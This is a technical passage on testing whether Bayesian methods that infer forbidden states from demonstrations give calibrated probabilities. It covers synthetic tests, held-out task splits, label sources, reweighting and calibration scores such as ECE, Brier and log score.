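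An error is harder to detect when it omits a smaller share of the data. When the faulty program in their test dropped one of three observations, the error showed up in the likelihood after about 20 simulations. The discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations when the program dropped one of 20. A constraint-inference program that skips the last demonstration in each file could therefore pass a test with many demonstrations but fail one with three.

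A posterior can also give every state the right probability but get the dependence between states wrong. A sampler that treated cells a and b of the earlier example as independent would pass any test of single cells and still understate the chance that their route is closed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes the same point about ranks, noting that the joint posterior may be wrong even if each unknown passes on its own. The tester should therefore add events that involve several states, such as whether any cell on a candidate route is forbidden, and score them like single states.

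The same work separates weak information from miscalibration, which matters for uninformed states. A posterior that stays near 0.2 in cells that nobody would have used is calibrated if a fifth of such cells are forbidden, so calibration alone can't show that inference has learned anything. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) added a calibration penalty to the training of neural networks that estimate posteriors. It kept the usual reward for placing high probability on the true value, because a network could eliminate the penalty by always returning the prior.

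### What a pass proves

If the test finds no gaps, the simulator, the inference program and its sampling algorithm are consistent with each other within the test's precision. Talts and colleagues limit the conclusion to the computation, since the test would pass even if no real building or worker fit the program's assumptions.

Testing a method on data that meet its assumptions is useful because approximate methods often fail even when their assumptions hold. *OneFlowSBI* (Nautival, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural method on ten standard problems, with 1,000 simulated cases each. The method's posteriors were close to calibrated on eight problems, slightly overconfident on one and clearly overconfident on the other.

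If the simulator and the inference program share code, the test can pass despite a bug in that code. For example, if both call a function that wrongly allows diagonal moves through the corner of a wall, their results will still match. Writing the simulator separately, preferably from the written description of the model, protects against this.

A failed test shows that there is a mismatch but not where it is. To find the cause, the tester can shrink the grid until every constraint can be listed. A grid of twelve cells has 4,096 possible constraints, so a short program can compute the posterior exactly, as in the table of the first section. If the sampler's output differs from the exact posterior, the sampler is wrong. If they match and the test still fails, the simulator differs from the model.

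An engineer with one building may care less about typical draws from the prior than about the demonstrations already collected. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the check to that case. For constraints, this would mean drawing them from the posterior given the real demonstrations, simulating further demonstrations under each draw, and inferring again from the real and simulated demonstrations together. This checks the sampler in the region that matters for the building, but it does not test the assumptions, because the simulated workers still follow the model.

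*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of calibration failing when the assumptions don't hold. The researchers trained one network to infer the parameters of several families of models of human decision-making. Its posteriors were well calibrated on 1,000 model variants of the kinds it had trained on. On data from a family it had never seen, it still partly recovered the parameters, but its posteriors were miscalibrated until the researchers trained it further on that family.

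### A completed test on reward posteriors

The closest completed test concerns rewards instead of constraints. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred each state's reward from demonstrations. They generated 100 random eight-by-eight grids, drew each state's reward from a normal distribution and simulated five demonstrations of five steps in each grid. They used the same normal distribution as the prior and set the rationality in the inference to match the simulated demonstrator's.

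They compared three methods. ValueWalk, which draws Markov chain samples from the posterior, served as the reference. The new method, QVIRL, and an older one, AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), are variational, meaning they fit a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. A calibrated 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval |
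|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (reference) | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% |

AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though Bajgar and colleagues supplied it with the grid's dynamics, which the original version lacks, and tuned its main setting on ten extra grids. They found that a low value of this setting returned the posterior to the prior and a high value collapsed it almost to a point.

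The percentages pool all 64 states, so they don't show how the methods did on unvisited states, but we can work out some limits. Five demonstrations of five steps visit at most 25 states, which leaves at least 39 unvisited. AVRIL's intervals contained the true reward in about 33.3 states per grid. Even if all of those were unvisited, its coverage on unvisited states would be at most 33.3/39, or about 85%, so it was overconfident there too. The same arithmetic puts QVIRL's coverage on unvisited states anywhere from 84% to 100%, so it may also have been somewhat overconfident there, despite its good overall figure. Reporting coverage separately for visited and unvisited states would have shown whether it was, with no extra simulation.

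Their generator also links rewards to terminal states, where an episode ends, in a way that can hide errors. After drawing the rewards, it made the tenth of states with the highest rewards terminal, along with some others chosen at random. The methods were given the grid's dynamics, which would normally include which states are terminal, but their prior treated every reward as an independent draw. Where the demonstrations give no information about a state's reward, the 90% interval ends at the 95th percentile of the prior. The rewards of the high-reward terminal states start at about the 90th percentile, so about half of them would lie outside the interval. The other states' rewards would fall inside slightly too often, about 94% of the time, and the pooled coverage would still be 90%.

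Bajgar and colleagues did not directly test the probability that a state is forbidden. A tester with a reward posterior could come closer by choosing a reward threshold in advance, such as −5, and comparing the predicted probability that rewards fall below it with how often they do.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

Once the matched test passes, the tester can change the world generator and leave the inference program unchanged. Any gap that then appears comes from the changed assumption. In the three-route example, we can compute the gaps exactly. After three detours, the program still gives 0.940 for x and 0.205 for z, because its data and assumptions are the same. The new generator changes how often x and z are forbidden in the worlds that produce three detours.

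| True process | x forbidden | Gap at x | z forbidden | Gap at z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.940 | 0 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Each cell forbidden with probability 0.4, not 0.2 | 0.977 | −0.037 | 0.407 | −0.202 |
| Demonstrator half as rational as assumed | 0.816 | +0.124 | 0.244 | −0.039 |
| Route through x no better than the detour | 0.664 | +0.276 | 0.204 | +0.001 |
| Obstacles tend to cover both x and z | 0.941 | −0.001 | 0.715 | −0.510 |

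Raising the true density of forbidden cells from 0.2 to 0.4 multiplies the prior odds by 8/3 and every cell's posterior odds by about the same factor. For x, the posterior odds rise from about 16:1 to about 42:1, which changes the probability only slightly. For z, they rise from about 1:4 to about 2:3, which doubles the probability.

**The demonstrator's rationality.** Halving the rationality replaces each route's weight with its square root, so the weights 3, 1 and 0.01 become 1.73, 1 and 0.1. A less careful demonstrator takes the detour more often by chance, so three detours multiply the odds that x is forbidden by about 18 instead of 63. The program is therefore too sure that x is forbidden.

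An error in the demonstrator model can affect different cells depending on the number of demonstrations. After thirty detours, x is almost certainly forbidden under either rationality, and its gap disappears. The program gives z a 0.252 probability of being forbidden, but the correct value is 0.814. With x closed, the less rational demonstrator would take the route through z about once in 11 trips if it were open. The program's model puts this rate at only once in 101 trips, so thirty trips that avoid z raise its probability only slightly. The gap at z is now −0.56, which is dangerous because the planner will treat a probably forbidden cell as a moderate risk.

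Overestimating rationality distorts the probability for x more than underestimating it by the same factor. If the true rationality is double the assumed value, the correct probability for x is 0.996, so the gap is only −0.056. Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they ran their method with correct and incorrect rationality values on 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. They measured the probability the method gave to the demonstrator's best action, rather than calibration, and concluded that a slight underestimate was safer than an overestimate. With few demonstrations, a deliberate underestimate did better than the true value.

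The program can also assume the wrong reward. Suppose the floor at x is uneven, so the route through it is no better than the detour. The route's true weight is 1, but the program still assumes 3. It therefore mistakes dislike of the route for a prohibition and overstates the probability of a prohibition at x by 0.276, while the probability for z is unaffected. Unlike the error at x from wrong rationality, this error can grow with more data. If workers strongly dislike the route and its true weight is 0.05, the correct probability for x is 0.224 after three detours and 0.289 after ten, while the program's probability rises from 0.940 to more than 0.99999.

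Many priors treat cells as independent, but real obstacles cover several neighbouring cells. Suppose x and z are neighbours. Each is still forbidden with probability 0.2, but both are forbidden with probability 0.15, and each alone with probability 0.05. Evidence that x is forbidden is now also evidence that z is forbidden. In worlds with three detours, z is forbidden 71.5% of the time, but the program's posterior for z stays at 0.205 because it assumes independence.

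The program makes the opposite error when the demonstrators walk through x. In that case x is open and z is forbidden only about 6% of the time (0.05/0.8), but the program still gives z a probability of about 0.2 of being forbidden. Averaged over all worlds, the two errors nearly cancel. Grouping cells by predicted visits doesn't separate them, because the program predicts few visits to z in either case. The tester has to group cells by what the demonstrations imply about their neighbours, for example by whether any neighbour was visited or has a posterior probability above 0.5 of being forbidden.

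When constraints are clustered, the program's single-cell probabilities stay calibrated far from any evidence, but its path risks are too high. For a path through two neighbouring cells far from any evidence, it calculates a risk of 0.36, while the true risk under the clustered process is 0.25.

### Settings worth running

A small set of experiments covers these cases. The settings below assume a program with an independent prior of 0.2 per cell. The lowest density, 0.07, is close to the density of Glazier and colleagues' random grids.

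| What to vary | Settings | Where to look for gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Density of forbidden cells | 0.07, 0.2, 0.4 | Uninformed cells |
| Clustering, at the same density | Single cells, blocks of four, walls of ten | Cells beside inferred obstacles or visited floor; whole paths |
| True rationality, relative to the assumed value | 0.5, 1, 2 | Bypassed cells with few demonstrations; rarely used cells with many |
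| Reward of one type of floor | As assumed; lower than assumed | Bypassed cells of that type |
| Demonstrations per task | 3, 10, 30, 100 | All groups, to see which gaps shrink and which grow |

The matched settings come first, at every number of demonstrations, because if the program fails there, a gap in a later experiment could come from either the computation or the changed assumption. Changing one of the first four rows at a time then gives eight settings including the matched one, or 32 with the four numbers of demonstrations. With 100 worlds each, that is 3,200 runs of the inference program. One run took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core in Bajgar and colleagues' small environments, so the whole set would need roughly 100 to 800 core-hours at that speed, and the runs can go in parallel. Talts and colleagues say that even a few simulations will catch gross errors,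 so a short trial is worthwhile before the full set.

A few combinations of errors are worth testing in their own runs, because errors can offset each other. For example, if the true density is 0.4 and the demonstrator is also half as rational as assumed, x is forbidden 92.5% of the time after three detours. That is close to the stated 94.0%, so the program would pass a test that covered only bypassed cells. But z is forbidden 46.7% of the time, more than twice the stated 20.5%.

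## Testing on regions withheld from real demonstrations

On a real site nobody drew the constraint from a known prior, so the tester has no list of forbidden cells to compare with the posterior. The tester can instead hide some of the demonstrations, infer the constraint from the rest and check the result against the hidden ones. Whether this works depends on which demonstrations the tester hides.

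### Deleting every trip through a region

In the earlier example, suppose that both the route through cell x (weight 3) and the detour (weight 1) are allowed. About 9 of 12 recorded trips then pass through x. The tester deletes those nine trips to find out what probability the method would give x if nobody had been there. With only the three detours left, the method gives x the same 0.94 probability of being forbidden as before. Since x is open, the method looks badly overconfident, but the tester caused this error by deleting the trips.

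The likelihood assumes that the recordings are a fair sample of what the workers did. Every trip left after the deletion avoids x whether or not x is forbidden, so these trips contain no evidence about x. A program that took the deletion into account would leave the probability that x is forbidden at its prior value of 0.2.

Any method that learns from avoidance can make this mistake. In a running example from Liu and colleagues, a learner plans the shortest path to a goal. If the expert took a different path, the learner marks the region its own path crossed as infeasible and plans again, until the two paths match. It would also mark a region as infeasible if the tester had removed the demonstrations that crossed it.

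More data make the error worse. If one trip in ten uses an open cell and the tester deletes those trips from a set of 120, the other 108 multiply the odds that the cell is forbidden by $(10/9)^{108}$, or about 87,000. Deleting only the steps that enter the cell doesn't help, because the remaining steps at the junction all turn away from it.

A random split avoids the bias but leaves x in the demonstrations. If the tester withholds six of the 12 trips at random, at least three of the remaining six pass through x.

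### Withholding whole tasks

The remedy is to withhold every demonstration of a task, the *held-out task*, from inference and keep every demonstration of the other tasks. The likelihood is already conditioned on the start and goal, so selecting demonstrations by their start and goal doesn't distort it, and the kept demonstrations remain a complete sample of behaviour in their own tasks.

Suppose the 12 trips above run from the loading dock to the shelves, and five others run from the office to the shelves. From the office, the route through x is awkward and has weight 0.1 against 1 for the alternative. The tester withholds all 12 dock trips. If all five office trips avoid x, they multiply the odds that it is forbidden by $1.1^5$, about 1.6, and the posterior is 0.29, which is fair given such weak evidence. If an office trip crosses x, then x is a demonstrated state and the tester excludes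 it from the test.

The tester must choose which tasks to withhold without looking at the recorded paths. Many real data sets contain each start and goal only once, so withholding a task removes only one trip. If the 12 trips had 12 different starts, withholding every task whose trip crossed x would delete the same nine trips as before and give the same 0.94. The tester can safely choose tasks using the map, the known reward and the routes that the demonstrator model predicts when there is no unknown constraint.

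The tester can empty a chosen region by withholding tasks, starting with those predicted to use it most, until the kept trips are predicted to visit each of its cells fewer than 0.1 times in total. If the predictions are right, the kept trips then raise each cell's odds of being a constraint by only about 10%, so this mainly tests the prior. Withholding tasks at random leaves a more natural mix of bypassed and uninformed states. Neither method works on a site with only one task, so the tester has to keep all the demonstrations there and get labels elsewhere.

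### What ecologists learned about blocks and buffers

Ecologists face a similar problem when they test maps that predict, for example, where a species lives. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) reviewed ways to split structured data for cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of the data and predicts the rest. They simulated species counts on a 50-by-50 grid in 100 landscapes. For each landscape, they compared the cross-validation error from each split with the model's error on the other 99 landscapes. Random splits underestimated the error because they left test cells close to training cells.

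Withholding square blocks brought the estimates closer to the true error, but the blocks had to be much larger than the distance (about 10 cells) over which the model's errors were correlated. A buffer, which leaves out all training cells within a fixed distance of a test cell, was enough when it was as wide as the correlation distance.

Their study of 43 elk in Canada is closer to constraint inference, because each elk supplied many position records, just as each task supplies many trips. A model of the elk's habitat choices seemed outstanding when they split the records at random, so that every elk appeared in both the training and test data. Its performance was lower and varied much more when they withheld whole animals. Performance dropped no further when they also made sure that the withheld animals' home ranges didn't overlap with the others', which suggests that the individual animal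 was the right unit to withhold.

A tester can't copy the ecologists' buffer directly. Leaving out a training point near the test area only loses information in their data, but in constraint inference, deleting every demonstration that comes within ten cells of a region repeats the deletion error over a larger region. The tester can instead withhold the tasks predicted to come that close, or keep the demonstrations as they are and exclude the cells nearest to them from the score.

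The buffer prevents results on easy cells from being taken as evidence about hard ones. Obstacles and open floor both extend over neighbouring cells, so the cells beside a kept trip are open more often than the cells further in. Agreement at the edge of a region is therefore weak evidence about its interior. If storage racks are about eight cells long, a buffer of eight cells is a reasonable start.

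Researchers disagree about whether to separate training and test data this strictly. Wadoux and colleagues (2021) argued against it in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. According to Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, both camps found that random splits overstate a model's accuracy when the data are clustered, and Wadoux and colleagues also showed that spatial splits can greatly understate it when the data are spread evenly. For one global map of nematode worms, switching from a random split to a spatial one lowered the share of variance explained from 0.46 to 0.19.

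Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend splits that match how the model will be used. In a good split, the distances from test points to their nearest training points have a similar distribution to the distances from prediction locations to their nearest data points. For constraint inference, the tester can list the undemonstrated states that the planner enters on new tasks, record each state's distance from the demonstrations and its predicted visits, and then look for a split whose test states have a similar mix of both.

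A split can also go wrong if it removes a whole kind of place. If all the held-out tasks lie in the cold store, the method has to infer the cold store's rules from trips made elsewhere. That is a fair test only if the robot will face the same situation. To avoid this, Roberts and colleagues suggest assigning blocks to groups in a checkerboard pattern, or trying many random assignments and keeping the one whose groups are most alike. They also suggest repeating the test with blocks of different sizes to find the point beyond which predictions are no longer useful. For constraints, the tester would withhold more and more tasks to see how far from the remaining demonstrations the probabilities can still be trusted. Repeated splits of one building test the same walls, so they don't add independent evidence about how the method performs in other buildings.

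Withholding tasks also leaves less data for inference, which can change the gap by itself. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) separates the two effects with a control. For each buffer width up to 30 km, the researchers trained models after removing as many forest parcels at random as the buffer excluded. A tester can likewise withhold an equal number of tasks at random and compare the gaps on states that the kept trips don't reach in either split.

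The split tests a posterior inferred from only some of the demonstrations, but the planner will normally use one inferred from all of them. Roberts and colleagues consider this harmless for prediction error, since a model with more data should do better. Calibration may not improve with more data, because a program that assumes the wrong reward can become more overconfident with every added trip, as the synthetic tests showed. Some of the test labels should therefore come from states that no demonstration in the full data set reached.

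### Withheld trips show only what is allowed

If a withheld trip crosses a cell, the cell is open, unless the worker broke the rule. If no withheld trip crosses it, the cell may be forbidden or just out of the way. Withheld demonstrations alone therefore measure only false alarms, where the method gives an open cell a high probability of being forbidden.

False alarms don't measure calibration, because the true constraint affects which cells the withheld trips cross. Even an exact posterior shows a gap of +0.2 if it gives each of those cells a probability of 0.2, while a method that gave every cell zero would look perfect.

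Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove a related limit for constraints on average cost. When the demonstrators' rewards are unknown, safe demonstrations alone can show only that mixtures of the demonstrated policies are safe. For any other policy, some choice of rewards and constraints makes every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe.

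Withheld trips can still give an upper bound on the frequency of forbidden states. Suppose a group of 100 cells, chosen using only the kept demonstrations, has a mean stated probability of 0.7 of being forbidden, and withheld trips cross 45 of them. At most 55 cells are then forbidden, so the mean stated probability is too high by at least 0.15. This bound can prove that the probabilities are too high, but not that they are too low.

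The tester can also predict whether a trip enters a given cell, which the withheld trips fully reveal. If cell x has a 0.2 probability of being forbidden and a worker free to enter it would do so on 75% of trips, the predicted chance that the next trip enters x is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. The tester compares these predictions with how often the withheld trips enter each cell. This test can detect errors in both directions, but it checks the posterior and the demonstrator model together. Workers who avoid x because the floor is uneven would produce the same mismatch as a ban that the method had missed.

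### Where labels for forbidden states can come from

A full calibration test needs labels from some source other than the demonstrations.

| Source | What it can label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to an expert | Any state, allowed or forbidden | Experts disagree, or give the official rule when practice differs |
| Written rules | Forbidden states across the whole site | Silence doesn't mean permission |
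| Physical inspection | Obstacles and hazards anywhere an inspector can go | Customs leave no physical trace |
| Logged violations | Forbidden states that somebody entered | No entries where nobody goes, and minor breaches go unreported |
| Simulators | Any state, including those where failure is unavoidable | They contain only the constraints that someone modelled |

Asking the people who work there is usually the best way to learn about an unwritten rule, such as avoiding a certain strip of floor. Inspection is better for finding a pit or a weak floor. Written rules are easy to obtain, but if the engineer used them to build the prior, testing against them only shows that the program read them correctly.

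Violation logs give forbidden labels and withheld trips give allowed ones, but the frequency of forbidden labels in a combined set would be meaningless because it would depend on how many incidents people reported and how many trips the tester withheld. Records of people stopping a robot have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues mention such interventions as a source of training data for situations where people can't give demonstrations. As test labels, they cover only the places the robot tried to go, and a nervous supervisor may stop it well before it reaches anything forbidden.

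When labels come from questions or inspections, the tester can choose which states to label, and it is safest to choose them at random. Wadoux and colleagues recommend random sampling for maps, because a sample drawn with known probabilities gives a valid estimate of accuracy without any model of how neighbouring places resemble each other. Such a sample likewise gives a valid estimate of how frequent forbidden cells are in one building. If the source can label any state, the tester also has no need to withhold regions from the demonstrations, since the tester can label states that the full set never reached.

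Withheld trips still save effort because they show the tester that 45 of the 100 cells in the group above are open, so the tester needs to ask about only some of the other 55. If a random 20 of those include 8 forbidden cells, about 22 of the 55 are forbidden, which is 22% of the whole group. The mean stated probability is 0.7, so the gap is about +0.48. Pooling the 45 known open cells with the 20 answers would give 8/65, or 12%, which is too low because open cells would be overrepresented.

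### Positive and unlabelled data

The withheld trips give *positive and unlabelled data*, in which some examples have one label and the rest have none. The positive examples are the cells those trips crossed, which are allowed. The unlabelled examples are a mixture of forbidden cells and allowed cells that nobody used. Lindner and colleagues point to a related problem, one-class classification, in which every training example belongs to the same class.

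The frequency of forbidden cells is recoverable from such data if we know how likely an allowed cell was to get its label. Let $e_s$ be the probability that at least one withheld trip crosses state $s$ if $s$ is allowed. Each crossed state then stands for $1/e_s$ allowed states, and the estimated number of allowed states in a group is

$$\sum_{s\ \text{crossed}}\frac{1}{e_s}.$$

Suppose withheld trips cross 40 of 100 cells. If each allowed cell has a 0.5 chance of being crossed, then about 80 cells are allowed and about 20 are forbidden. But if the true chance is 0.4, the same 40 crossings imply that all 100 cells are allowed.

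That sensitivity is a serious weakness, because $e_s$ usually has to come from the demonstrator model. An engineer who overestimates how much workers like a route will give its cells too high a probability of being forbidden. The same mistake makes $e_s$ too high and the estimated number of allowed cells too low, so the inflated probabilities can seem to match the estimate. The method also fails for uninformed states. If $e_s$ is 0.0075, the estimated number of allowed cells is zero with no crossings and jumps to 133 with one. The method is still useful as a rough check when nobody can label forbidden states directly.

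### Reweighting queries chosen by uncertainty

Sometimes the labels already exist because someone asked an expert about the states where the posterior was least certain. Active learning produces such queries because it chooses questions to get the most information from each one. Answers that were used to update the posterior can't also be used to test the updated version, but they can still be used to test the earlier one.

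Suppose a method states a probability of 0.1 for 900 cells and 0.5 for another 100, but 20% of the 900 and 50% of the 100 are actually forbidden. Over all 1,000 cells, the mean stated probability is 0.14 and the forbidden frequency is 0.23, a gap of −0.09. The engineer selected each of the 900 cells for a query with probability 0.1 and each of the 100 uncertain cells with probability 0.9. That gives 90 answers from each set, of which 18 and 45 are "forbidden". Among the 180 queried cells, the mean stated probability is 0.30 and the forbidden frequency is 0.35. The gap shrinks to −0.05 because the queries overrepresent the uncertain cells, where the stated probability is correct.

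To correct this, the tester divides each answer's contribution by the probability of asking about that state, $a_s$. With $q_s$ the stated probability and $F_s$ the 0-or-1 outcome, as before, and $n$ the number of states in the group, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{gap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\ \text{queried}}\frac{q_s-F_s}{a_s}.$$

In the example, the forbidden frequency becomes (18/0.1 + 45/0.9)/1,000 = 0.23 and the mean stated probability becomes 0.14, so the estimated gap is −0.09, which is correct. To estimate the gap over the states a planner enters, the tester replaces $1/n$ with each state's share of those entries.

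*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) gives the general form of this correction, which weights each case by how common it is in use divided by how common it is in the test. It requires every kind of case that occurs in use to have some chance of appearing in the test. Always asking about the most uncertain state breaks this condition, because $a_s$ is zero for the confident states and no weight can make up for missing answers. Reserving some of the questions, perhaps a fifth, for states drawn uniformly at random fixes this.

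If nobody recorded the selection probabilities, the tester can use Brenning and Suesse's own method, which weights the test cases to match the cases encountered in use on a few measured properties, such as distance from the data. In their simulations, this removed most of the bias when the test cases covered the full range. For constraints, the tester could match on stated probability, predicted visits and distance. This assumes that among states similar on all three, the choice of which to ask about was unrelated to the answer. An engineer who asked mainly about places that looked dangerous would violate that assumption.

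### A protocol

1. Before looking at any labels, write down what counts as forbidden, which states the test covers and how to group them.
2. List the tasks by start and goal. Merge tasks that are nearly identical, so that a held-out task has no near-copy among the kept ones.
3. Choose several sets of held-out tasks, using the map, the known reward and the predicted routes, but not the recorded paths.
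4. For each set, run the inference on the kept tasks only and save the posterior before opening the withheld trips.
5. Sort the states that the kept trips never visited into groups, and mark those within the buffer distance.
6. Use the withheld trips to mark open cells, checking any cell that only one worker crossed, since that worker may have broken the rule.
7. Draw a random sample of the remaining states in each group, record each one's selection probability, and have an expert or inspector label it without seeing the posterior.
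8. Compute the weighted gap in each group. Report the buffer cells separately, and give the spread over the different splits.
9. Repeat steps 5, 7 and 8 for the posterior that uses all the demonstrations, which is the one the planner will rely on.

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the gap that matters and on how strongly neighbouring states depend on each other.

### Published splits of this kind

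Lindner and colleagues withheld a whole task in a driving simulator, learning constraints from cars turning left or right at a junction and testing them on driving straight across. In ten-by-ten grids, they also learned constraints with one set of goals and tested them with another. They measured the resulting policy's reward and constraint violations. Their method returns a set of safe policies without probabilities, so it has no calibration to test, but the driving split would also suit a Bayesian method.

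Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) came closer to a calibration test in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*. They used the recorded path of a simulated scouting robot, which could see only part of its surroundings, to sample many possible obstacle maps. After every ten new samples, they planned paths between 5,000 random pairs of starts and goals, looking for paths that were safe in as many of the sampled maps as possible, and reported the share that missed the true obstacles. They treated the sampled maps as equally likely, so each path had a stated risk equal to the share of maps in which it hit something. Comparing the mean stated risk with the share of paths that hit a true obstacle would have tested path calibration with no further simulation, although only for that one environment.

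## Computing calibration scores and the sample sizes they need

The tester has one record per state, whether the labels come from synthetic worlds or from inspections of a real site. Each record contains the stated probability $q_s$, the 0-or-1 outcome $F_s$, the state's group and the world it came from. Because errors in opposite directions cancel in the calibration gap, the tester also needs other scores, though each of those misses some kinds of error too.

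### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

To draw a *reliability diagram*, the tester sorts the states into bins by stated probability. Bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ states, with mean stated probability $\bar q_b$ and forbidden frequency $\bar F_b$. The tester plots each bin as a point, with $\bar q_b$ on the horizontal axis and $\bar F_b$ on the vertical axis. If the posterior is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. Points above the diagonal are the dangerous ones, because more states in those bins are forbidden than the posterior implies.

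The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar q_b-\bar F_b\big|.$$

Suppose 200 of a site's 1,000 undemonstrated cells are forbidden: 160 of the 200 cells in the east wing and 40 of the 800 elsewhere. Three posteriors assign each cell a probability of being forbidden. The flat one assigns 0.2 to every cell. The sharp one assigns 0.8 in the east wing and 0.05 elsewhere, which are the true frequencies. The underconfident one assigns 0.6 and 0.1.

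| Posterior | Gap | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Sharp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.259 |
| Timid | 0 | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.291 |

The gap is zero for all three. The ECE detects the timid posterior's errors but gives the flat posterior a perfect score, although a planner using the flat posterior would rate a route through the east wing the same as an equally long route that avoids it.

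### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_s (q_s-F_s)^2.$$

If every state in a bin has the same stated probability, the bin's average squared error is

$$\bar F_b(1-\bar q_b)^2+(1-\bar F_b)\bar q_b^2=(\bar q_b-\bar F_b)^2+\bar F_b(1-\bar F_b).$$

The first term on the right is the miscalibration, and the second is the variation left among the states in the bin. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) works through the remaining algebra. With $\bar F$ as the overall frequency, the result is

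$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\tfrac{n_b}{n}(\bar q_b-\bar F_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\tfrac{n_b}{n}(\bar F_b-\bar F)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar F(1-\bar F)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is zero for a calibrated posterior. Resolution measures how well the posterior separates states with different frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.16 in the example. The flat posterior has no resolution, so its Brier score is twice that of the timid posterior.

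Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability term, because it then scores better than always forecasting the base rate. In his artificial example, the forecast probability equals the true frequency for five of six equally common kinds of case, but is 1 for the sixth, where the true frequency is 0.55. This error makes the reliability term 0.034, while the resolution is 0.029, so the forecast scores worse than the base rate forecast.

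Among uninformed states, even the exact posterior hardly separates forbidden cells from free ones, so low resolution isn't always a fault. Resolution is more useful for comparing two methods on the same bypassed states.

Good resolution can offset poor calibration in the total Brier score, so the tester should report its components as well. The score also changes little with large relative errors at low probabilities. Stating 0.001 when the true frequency is 0.01 understates the risk tenfold but adds only 0.000081 to the score, the same amount as stating 0.500 when the frequency is 0.509.

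### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors near 0 and 1:

$$\text{Log score}=-\frac1n\sum_s\big[F_s\ln q_s+(1-F_s)\ln(1-q_s)\big].$$

It also has a calibration part. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the true frequencies and the stated probabilities. Stating 0.001 when the true frequency is 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.0141, about 87 times as much as stating 0.500 when the true frequency is 0.509.

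But a single cell can make the log score infinite, however good the other probabilities are. This happens if, for example, none of 100 posterior samples forbids a cell that turns out to be forbidden, because its stated probability of being forbidden is then zero. A common remedy is to add one imaginary sample that forbids the cell and one that allows it. The stated probability becomes 1/102, and the penalty for that cell is about 4.6. The tester should fix this rule before seeing any labels, since the penalty depends on it. Like the Brier score, the log score also combines calibration with resolution, and it doesn't show whether the errors were dangerous or merely cautious.

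### Scoring undemonstrated states separately

All these scores look better when the tester includes states that the demonstrators visited. Suppose a site has 900 visited cells, all correctly given a near-zero probability of being forbidden, and 100 undemonstrated cells, each given a probability of 0.2 although 40 are forbidden. The stated probability is 0.2 too low in the undemonstrated cells, but the ECE over all 1,000 cells is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

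The Brier score is even more misleading here. Over all the cells it is 0.028, which is better than the 0.038 from predicting the base rate, so the posterior looks useful. On the 100 undemonstrated cells it is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 from predicting the base rate for those cells. The posterior's apparent skill comes entirely from the visited cells, which are known to be open.

Pooling can also hide errors that differ between groups of unknowns. In *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues inferred which factors affect the outcome of simulated experiments, drawing the true effects from the model's own prior. Among effects correctly identified as active, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92–93% of the time for single factors, but only about 75% of the time for two-factor interactions. In Wehenkel, Manduchi and colleagues' *Simulation-based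 Inference for Cardiovascular Models* (2023), a simple approximation tended to be overconfident for measurements compatible with two separate explanations and underconfident for the rest. Constraint inference has a similar ambiguity when either of two cells could explain a detour.

The tester should therefore compute every score separately for bypassed and uninformed states. The results can include a separate line for visited states, but the main figure should exclude them.

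### Bias from bins

With few labels, the ECE is well above zero even for an exact posterior. In a bin of 20 independent cells, each with a 0.2 probability of being forbidden, the observed frequency will differ from 0.2 by about 0.07 on average. The ECE ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel across bins, and ten such bins give an ECE of about 0.07. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times with 200 cases and 15 bins, and the ECE was consistently large.

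Using fewer bins reduces noise but lets overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) measured an error of about 0.02 for an image classifier with 15 bins, then used finer bins to show that the true error was at least twice that. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases are less biased than bins of equal width. Equal-width bins also suit planning poorly because ten of them put every probability below 0.1 into a single bin.

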